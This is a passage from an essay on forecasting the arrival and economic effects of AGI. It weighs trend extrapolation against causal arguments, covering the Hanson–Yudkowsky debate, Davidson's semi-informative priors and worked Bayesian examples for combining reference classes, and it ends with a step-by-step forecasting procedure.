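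Yudkowsky is especially wary of extending a trend past a change in whatever produced it. His main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every 18 months to two years. He once asked Kurzweil why his chart showed computing power growing at the same pace even after a $1,000 computer had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil answered offhand that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thinks the pace depends on how fast the engineers think, so superintelligent machines would change it.

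Yudkowsky believes that progress would be considerably faster than before if the engineers who improve computers were themselves programs running on those computers, since an engineer who thought a million times faster could do a year's thinking in about 31 seconds. Taken literally, his argument gives an absurd result, which he doesn't believe. If these engineers needed 18 months to double the speed of computers, they would then think twice as fast and need only nine months for the next doubling, then four and a half for the one after that, and the speed would become infinite after 36 months.

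The direction of the effect seems right, but its size depends on how much of the work is thinking. If engineers spend a quarter of the 18 months waiting for factories and tests, each doubling would still take four and a half months even if their thinking were infinitely fast. That would be four times the old pace, which is a large change but far less than a millionfold speedup. Yudkowsky recognises that fast minds would also need fast tools, which is a good reason for him not to give a number.

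In 2013 he connected his warning to an argument that the economist Robert Lucas had made in 1976. Unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, a pattern called the Phillips curve. Governments seemed able to get more people into work by accepting slightly higher prices. But economists had observed the pattern while the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, was trying to hold inflation down. When it stopped, firms and workers began to expect inflation and plan for it, and the pattern no longer held. The United States ended up with both high inflation and high unemployment.

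Lucas concluded that economists can't predict the effects of a new policy from patterns that arose under the old one. They need to model things that will stay the same under both, such as what people want and what technology allows. Yudkowsky likewise wants to forecast AGI with a model of how thinking produces progress, one that would still apply if the thinkers became faster or better designed.

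The Lucas critique is a stronger objection to extending Moore's law than to extending Hanson's series. Human engineers produced all of Moore's law, so the trend gives no information about what non-human engineers would do. But Hanson's series already includes several changes of cause, from genes to culture, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. If growth sped up by similar factors each time, another change of cause isn't in itself a reason to expect something different. However, the pattern has held through only two or three such changes, and one of them involves the brains of extinct animals.

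### Hanson's case for tested theories

Hanson's broader reply is that theories about causes are far too easy to invent. In *Test Near, Apply Far*, a December 2008 post, he writes that "Far is just the wrong place to try new things". He says we should first test new concepts on familiar things, where we can see whether they work, and apply only the successful ones to the distant future.

Hanson thought that Yudkowsky was relying on his own concepts, which few other people used and nobody had tested on a wide range of events. The two men agreed on quite a lot. Hanson listed among their shared beliefs that long-term trends only weakly suggest what will happen, and that mathematics and deep insights can be powerful compared with fitting trends. They disagreed mainly about how far someone should trust their own analysis.

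Research on overconfidence supports Hanson here. People are most overconfident when they get no feedback, and nobody gets feedback on a theory of superintelligence. Yudkowsky also wondered how often causal reasoning had beaten trend extrapolation when the two conflicted, and found it hard to think of a single case. So the weak inside view doesn't have a track record either, and its only support is how convincing each argument seems.

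Yudkowsky's best answer is that using only tested concepts can bias a forecast. Hanson had modelled a future economy in which companies run software copies of human brains, so growth comes from having many more workers. Yudkowsky thought faster, larger or better designed minds would matter more than extra copies, and that leaving them out because nobody can measure them would make the forecast too low. Hanson replied that leaving something out of a model doesn't mean he considers it negligible, since every model leaves things out. Yudkowsky accepted this, but said Hanson's omissions all biased the forecast in the same direction.

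That is probably too strong. Some obstacles are also hard to measure, such as experiments that can't be hurried and legal or political resistance, and leaving those out makes a forecast too high. But he is right that a factor can have an effect even if nobody has measured it.

### What people mean by "outside view"

Loose use of the term "outside view" has made this disagreement harder to settle. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argues in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that people now apply the term to many different methods, most of which have nothing to do with the original evidence for the outside view. He had earlier urged people to use the outside view much more, but then listed what people had meant by it in hundreds of conversations. The meanings included reference class forecasting, extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, and doubting a claim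 because it sounded like science fiction. Kokotajlo's lists of outside views and inside views both included the same researcher's model of AI timelines.

Kokotajlo guesses that only about a fifth of uses of the term "outside view" involve a reference class. He quotes someone who said we have to rely on the outside view for AGI because nobody has ever seen it take off. Kokotajlo thinks this is exactly backwards, since the outside view would work much better if we had seen it happen many times.

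He suggests dropping the term and naming the actual method. For example, he would call a comparison between a new case and a few loosely similar ones an analogy, not a reference class. By that standard, Hanson's forecast is an analogy combined with an extrapolation, and the evidence from theses and railways doesn't show that it is reliable.

One reader objected that people also misuse words like "truth" and "capitalism", and said that remembering to take an outside view had often improved the reader's own predictions. Another agreed that the term made Hanson's forecast sound stronger than it was, but still found it useful for telling arguments based on patterns apart from arguments based on mechanisms. It seems reasonable to keep the term for that purpose. But anyone who uses it to claim scientific support should be able to say which past cases they counted and how those cases turned out.

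### Everyone brings their own past cases

Even people who name their past cases may choose different ones, which is the reference class problem again. Yudkowsky complains that this always happens with AGI. Hanson compares AGI to farming and industry, while Kurzweil compares it to past progress in computing. An online commenter put it in the class of beliefs that a new world is coming, which according to him have been wrong every time. His choice of class makes that record almost inevitable, because a prediction of great change that came true, such as an early prediction of the industrial revolution, would no longer seem to belong in it. In Yudkowsky's experience, these discussions end with each person keeping their own reference class and refusing to argue further.

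He considers this disagreement a sign that the new case is too different from the old ones. Nobody argues about what to compare this year's Christmas shopping with, since last year's is the obvious choice. He also expects the outside view to work less well when a new case differs from the old ones more than those differ from each other. Hanson's series may pass this test, because animal brains and factories already have so little in common that AGI may not stand out. But if the cases vary that much, a forecaster should allow for a wide range of results, which makes the forecast less useful.

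Yudkowsky prefers to argue about causes, because each side can then look for evidence that the causes exist. He gives examples in which returns on investment differed widely. Chess programs need exponentially more computing power for steady gains in their ratings. Intel spent exponentially more on research, but the number of transistors on its chips grew even faster. The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, but it is doubtful that science changed the world more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. Yudkowsky argues that because all of these things happened, a good theory should explain them together, whereas someone choosing a single example could pick whichever one suits their view of AI.

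This test is demanding and would rule out many careless forecasts from either side. But nobody had a theory that passed it when he proposed it in 2013, and he presented finding one as an open problem. Arguments about causes can also fail to settle a disagreement. Yudkowsky and Christiano drew opposite conclusions about AI from the same differences between humans and chimpanzees.

### Recent forecasts of AI progress

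Some forecasts about AI can now be checked. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of experts, reported that its median expert seems to be underestimating progress, judging by recent benchmark results. In 2025 Kokotajlo and several colleagues published a more detailed forecast, *AI 2027*, a step-by-step scenario of how AI could take over AI research and soon surpass humans. They later graded it against events and found that progress was slower than they had forecast.

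The experts on the panel didn't all use one method, so the outside view alone doesn't explain their caution. Some may have looked at how slowly earlier technologies spread, while others may have had technical reasons to expect a slowdown. An outside view could also have produced a faster forecast, like the scenario's, since a forecaster who extended the recent trend in benchmark scores would have expected rapid progress.

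*AI 2027* combined both kinds of reasoning too. It extrapolated trends and made causal claims about how AI would speed up research. Like a building project, a detailed scenario is likely to fall behind schedule because many things have to go right in turn. If the events happen a year or two later than *AI 2027* predicted, its causal claims could still be correct, and it could still be closer to the truth than a forecast that put the same events decades later.

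Having many forecasts helps less than we might hope. A panel may answer hundreds of questions about AI, but the answers all depend on how quickly AI improved over the same few years. One unexpected advance, such as reasoning models, can make most of the cautious answers wrong at once. To compare the two approaches fairly, someone would have to ask both kinds of forecaster the same questions and score them over several periods in which progress sped up or slowed down for different reasons.

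These forecasts have also so far covered only a period when people still directed most AI research. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about what would happen after machines took over that work, and nobody has yet scored a forecast about that.

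## How to combine the two views in one forecast

Until somebody has scored such forecasts, anyone who takes both views seriously has to decide how much weight to give each. The calculations are easy, but choosing the inputs is much harder.

### Pulling an estimate towards the average

Kahneman and Tversky suggested a correction for people who have both a reference class and an opinion about the new case:

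forecast = class average + predictability × (own estimate − class average)

Predictability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how closely estimates of this kind have matched what happened. If it is 0, the estimates have no predictive value and the forecast is the class average, while at 1 the forecaster can use the estimate alone.

Suppose that a team (an invented one) expects to finish a program in 2 years, similar programs took 7 years on average, and predictability is 0.3. The forecast is

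7 + 0.3 × (2 − 7) = 5.5 years

People need this correction because they tend to match their predictions to their impressions. An editor who likes a manuscript more than 95% of the others he reads will probably predict that it will outsell 95% of them, even though he knows sales are hard to predict. A better guess is between the 95th percentile and the average.

The range of the forecast needs correcting too. Under standard assumptions, it should be √(1 − predictability²) times as wide as the range for the whole class. For the invented team, that makes it about 95% as wide, so the team's own knowledge hardly reduces the uncertainty.

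A publisher with good records can calculate predictability as the correlation between past predictions and actual sales. For a publisher without records, Kahneman and Tversky suggest asking how often an editor could tell which of two novels would sell more. If the editor would be right 80% of the time, predictability is roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. If he expects a novel to sell 12,000 copies and the average is 4,000, the corrected forecast is 8,800.

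Neither method works for a one-off event such as the arrival of AGI, because there are no earlier arrivals to check predictions against or to rank by date. A forecaster could still guess that AGI is harder to predict than tomorrow's temperature and easier than share prices, but that leaves a wide range of possible estimates of predictability. Kahneman and Tversky warn that people tend to set predictability too high, partly because they remember the hunches that came true. They also say that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure.

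The choice matters a great deal. Suppose a forecaster takes the central estimate from Hanson's series, a 126-fold speed-up in growth, but thinks on causal grounds that AGI would only double the growth rate. Applying the formula to the logarithms of these speed-ups gives a factor of 83 if predictability is 0.1, 36 if it is 0.3 and 3 if it is 0.9. The world economy would then double in about two months, five months or five years. (The forecaster is invented, and the calculation isn't Hanson's.)

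Corrected forecasts also rarely predict anything exceptional. Kahneman and Tversky accept this, because a forecaster who tries to catch the few exceptional cases will wrongly label many ordinary ones as exceptional. But a forecast close to the class average therefore isn't evidence against a break with the past, since the formula would give such a forecast almost regardless of whether a break is coming.

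### Updating on a causal argument

For a yes-or-no question, such as whether AGI will arrive before 2040, a forecaster can start with a probability from a reference class. They can then adjust it with Bayes' rule by comparing how likely the evidence would be if the answer were yes and if it were no.

In an invented example, the reference class gives a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. The forecaster then reads a causal argument for AGI before 2040 and finds it convincing. She thinks there was an 80% chance of this if AGI is coming by then and a 20% chance if it isn't. The argument is therefore four times likelier to convince her if its conclusion is true, and she multiplies the odds by four:

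(1/9) × (0.8/0.2) = 4/9

Odds of 4 to 9 are a probability of 4/13, or about 31%.

Her evidence is only that the argument convinced her, and people are often convinced by arguments that have nothing to do with the truth. Suppose there is an even chance that arguments of this kind carry no information, in which case she would have a 50% chance of being convinced whether or not AGI was coming. Her chance of being convinced is then

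- if AGI is coming: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65
- if it is not: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35

and the updated probability is

(0.1 × 0.65)/(0.1 × 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.35) = 0.065/0.38 ≈ 17%

This is less than halfway from 10% to 31%. Because AGI before 2040 started out unlikely, an informative argument for it had only a 26% chance of convincing her, against 50% for an uninformative one. Being convinced should therefore lower her probability that the argument is informative from a half to about a third.

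Her doubt about this whole kind of argument also limits the answer. Even if informative arguments never misled anyone, so that 0.8 and 0.2 became 1 and 0, the result would be only 25%. This may be why more detailed arguments about AI did so little to bring Hanson and Yudkowsky closer to agreement.

### Several reference classes at once

The 10% in that example was invented, but a real forecast needs a basis for its starting probability. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Davidson (2021) tried to derive one from several reference classes. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since heard only how much work went into the field each year and that nobody has built AGI. A prior is a probability held before considering further evidence, and Davidson's is "semi-informative" because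 it uses only this limited information.

He starts with a rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. According to Laplace, someone who knows only that the sun has risen on each of the last d days should give a probability of (d + 1)/(d + 2) that it will rise tomorrow. If each year is a trial, 64 years without AGI give a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036. But the same rule would have given AI researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years, which is absurd.

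Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year. If it is 1/N and n years have passed without AGI, the chance for the next year is

1/(N + n)

and the chance over the next k years is

k/(N + n + k − 1)

Another setting controls how quickly failures lower the probability, and these formulas use his usual choice. His best guess for the first-trial probability is 1/300. After 64 failures, the chance for the next year has fallen only to 1/364, and the chance by 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%. So if someone expected AGI to be hard from the start, decades of failure give them little reason to think it must be very far away.

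The first-trial probability comes from four reference classes. The table shows what each would imply by itself.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build, cautious estimate | 1/300 | 4.2% |
| The same class, optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 12% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 7.7% |
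| Important technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 8.9% |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 6.4% |

Davidson considers the first class the most relevant. He lists 11 successes in it, which took a median of 75 years. He chose them because they succeeded, so he also makes a more cautious estimate. His data are best for mathematical conjectures, but he doubts that proving one is much like building AGI. He thinks all these arguments are fairly weak and uses his judgement to combine them.

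The forecast depends on how much weight each estimate gets. Suppose someone uses only the optimistic and cautious estimates for the first class. The chance of AGI by 2036 is about 11% if the optimistic estimate starts with 90% of the weight, and under 5% if the cautious one does. These figures account for AGI not having arrived by 2020, which lowers the weight on the optimistic estimate because it implied a better than even chance of AGI by then.

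Davidson's definition of a trial matters even more. Besides counting each year as a trial, he tried counting each 1% increase in AI researchers' total work and, separately, each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system. Both were growing quickly, so these definitions gave many more trials before 2036. His central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4% with years to 8% with researchers' work and 15% with computing power.

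For his final estimate, Davidson assigned 30% of the weight to each definition and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. This produced an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Cautious inputs, with no weight on computing power, gave 1% by 2036, and aggressive inputs gave 18%. Davidson says he set these weights using intuition.

Davidson also calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6%. His definition requires a program that can do virtually any mental task as well and as cheaply as any person, and none existed by then. But 4.6% is a poor forecast now, because it relies on guesses from 2021 about spending and the number of researchers. Davidson also deliberately left out what AI systems can do. He thought in 2021 that this omission made his near-term probabilities too high, but given the progress that METR and others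 have measured since, it probably makes them too low.

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the report, says that the choice of reference classes "makes a really big difference". A commenter on the LessWrong copy calls the prior "useless", arguing that there was never a clear first trial whose chance of success could inform estimates for later ones. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, but Davidson also tried a version in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. That version made success in the early years far less likely, but after about fifty years its yearly chance of success was within a factor of two of the simpler version's, provided both gave the same chance over the first century.

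A reader of the forum post *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* thought that AGI should be closer than Davidson's prior suggests. If the number of people interested in when AGI will arrive keeps doubling until it does, about half of them will live during the last doubling, so anyone asking the question should expect to be near the end. This argument assumes that AGI stops the doubling, and people could have made the same argument in 1970.

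### Counting the same history twice

Davidson noticed that a forecaster could count the growth in research twice, once when choosing the first-trial probability and again when defining trials in terms of researchers or computing power. He advises forecasters who have already allowed for this growth in the first-trial probability to give more weight to the version that counts years as trials.

A forecaster who combines a historical trend with a causal story can easily count the same evidence twice. Hanson's series includes the arrival of humans as one of its jumps, and Yudkowsky uses the evolution of human brains as evidence that better thinking brings large returns. A forecaster who starts with a probability from Hanson's series and then raises it because of Yudkowsky's argument is partly using one event twice. Combining Kremer's model with a trend forecast creates a similar problem, because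 Kremer designed the model to explain the acceleration that the trend forecast also relies on.

Counting the same evidence twice can cause a large error. Suppose a forecaster starts with the 10% prior and considers two arguments, each four times as likely to be convincing if AGI is coming as if it isn't. If the arguments are independent, the odds are multiplied by sixteen, which gives 64%. If the second argument only repeats the evidence in the first, the forecast should stay at the 31% given by the first argument alone.

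Most real cases fall between these extremes. A forecaster can judge the overlap by imagining someone who already knows the historical series and asking how much the causal argument should still change their mind.

### How far to trust three events

A forecast from a short series depends on whether the series is a good guide at all, and the fitted curve can't answer that. One solution is to mix the model's forecast with whatever the forecaster would have said without it:

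forecast = trust × model's forecast + (1 − trust) × fallback

Suppose a model of growth modes gives a 60% chance of a new mode by 2075, and the forecaster's other evidence gives 10% (both figures are invented). Hanson's own doubts about his series suggest giving the model a weight of 50% to 75%, which produces a combined forecast of 35% to about 48%. Someone who considers three speed-ups far too few might give the model a weight of 20%, which produces a combined forecast of 20%.

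Better data would help little here. If historians improved the ancient population figures and the model's forecast fell from 60% to 55%, a forecaster who has 50% trust in the model would lower the final figure by only two and a half points. A successful prediction of a new jump would matter much more because it could raise the forecaster's trust in the model, but no model of growth modes has made one.

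Davidson uses the history of very large changes more modestly. He assumes that his class of technologies that transformed work and society has only two members, presumably farming and industry. He uses their rarity to set an upper limit on the chance of AGI in any year, and gets his estimate from other classes. Two events are much better evidence for a rough limit than for a date.

### When an average hides a disagreement

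*Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, a discussion of a forecast that used the human brain to estimate how much computing power AGI needs, includes the standard Bayesian rule for combining two normal distributions. The combined estimate is the average of their means, each weighted by 1/s², where s is that distribution's standard deviation. For example, if one surveyor measures a field as 98 metres long and an equally careful one gets 102, the best estimate is 100, which is more reliable than either measurement.

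Suppose one forecaster thinks AI will soon do its own research and expects AGI in 2030, while another thinks robots will need decades of practical experience and expects it in 2070. Each gives a standard deviation of five years. The surveyors' rule gives 2050, with a standard deviation of three and a half years. The combined forecast is narrower than either of theirs, even though it centers on a date both forecasters would consider extremely unlikely. They disagree about what causes progress, so at least one of them has the wrong model, and their errors won't cancel out.

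Averaging their probabilities is better. It puts about half the probability around 2030, half around 2070 and almost none around 2050. But then reporting only the average date would hide the disagreement again, which could lead to bad decisions. Similarly, a two-metre wall is no use to a town that expects either a four-metre flood or no flood.

Averaging too early also makes it harder to learn from later evidence. In one of Davidson's examples, a forecaster gives equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000. By 2020, the lack of AGI has cut the weight on 1/10 to about 7%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 5.4%. If the forecaster had averaged the three probabilities in 1956 and kept only the result, about 1/27, the same formula would give 15%. The average doesn't show that most of its value came from the 1/10 hypothesis, which fits the later evidence badly.

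### Track records and strong causal arguments

The best argument for weighting methods by track record is that the alternative is to weight them by how convincing they seem, and people are often overconfident about that. Suppose two methods start with equal weight, and on each of five questions the first gave a probability of 70% to what happened and the second gave 40%. Each result multiplies the odds in favour of the first method by 1.75. Five results multiply them by about 16, so the first method should get 94% of the weight.

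That assumes the questions are independent, but the answers to five questions about AI over the same few years are so correlated that they provide closer to one question's worth of evidence. The first method's weight should therefore be only a little more than 64%. Track records are a good basis for weighting forecasts of next year's benchmark scores, but a weak basis for choosing between theories of a new growth mode.

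A causal argument should sometimes outweigh even a very long trend, such as von Foerster's population curve. People already knew in 1960 that families in industrial countries had become smaller over the long run as incomes rose, even though many of those countries were then having a baby boom. Anyone who expected the rest of the world to follow had a good reason to reject the curve and would have been right, but they would have had to wait for confirmation because population growth kept speeding up for several more years.

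That argument was strong because it identified a condition the trend depended on, and people had already observed that condition changing in many countries. The claim that machines could restore the link between output and the number of workers is weaker, because nobody has yet observed this change in a whole economy. Yudkowsky's claim that self-improvement would be very fast has less support still, because it also requires an estimate of how quickly improvements get harder to find. A forecaster could reasonably change a growth forecast a lot based on the claim about workers, and much less based on the claim about self-improvement.

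If someone worries about missing a disaster, it is better to take precautions than to raise their estimate of its probability above what they think is accurate. People do this when they insure a house that probably won't burn down.

### A procedure for any such forecast

1. Write down the event, the date and the measurement that will settle whether it happened.
2. Write down the rule for choosing past cases, and use it to look for cases in which nothing followed. Do this for at least two reference classes, and work out what each would predict alone.
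3. Write out the causal argument separately and cross out any evidence that the reference classes already use. Judge the argument by what remains.
4. For a yes-or-no question, estimate how likely the argument would be to convince you if its conclusion were false, allow for the chance that such arguments carry no information, and update the odds. For a date or an amount, use the correction formula with both a low and a high predictability.
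5. If the forecast relies on a model fitted to a handful of events, decide what you would predict without the model and how far you trust it, then mix the two.
6. Repeat the calculation with other reasonable reference classes and weights, as in a robustness check, and report the range of answers.
7. If the forecast combines incompatible accounts of what causes progress, give each account's prediction and its weight. Name something that could happen in the next year or two that would change the weights.
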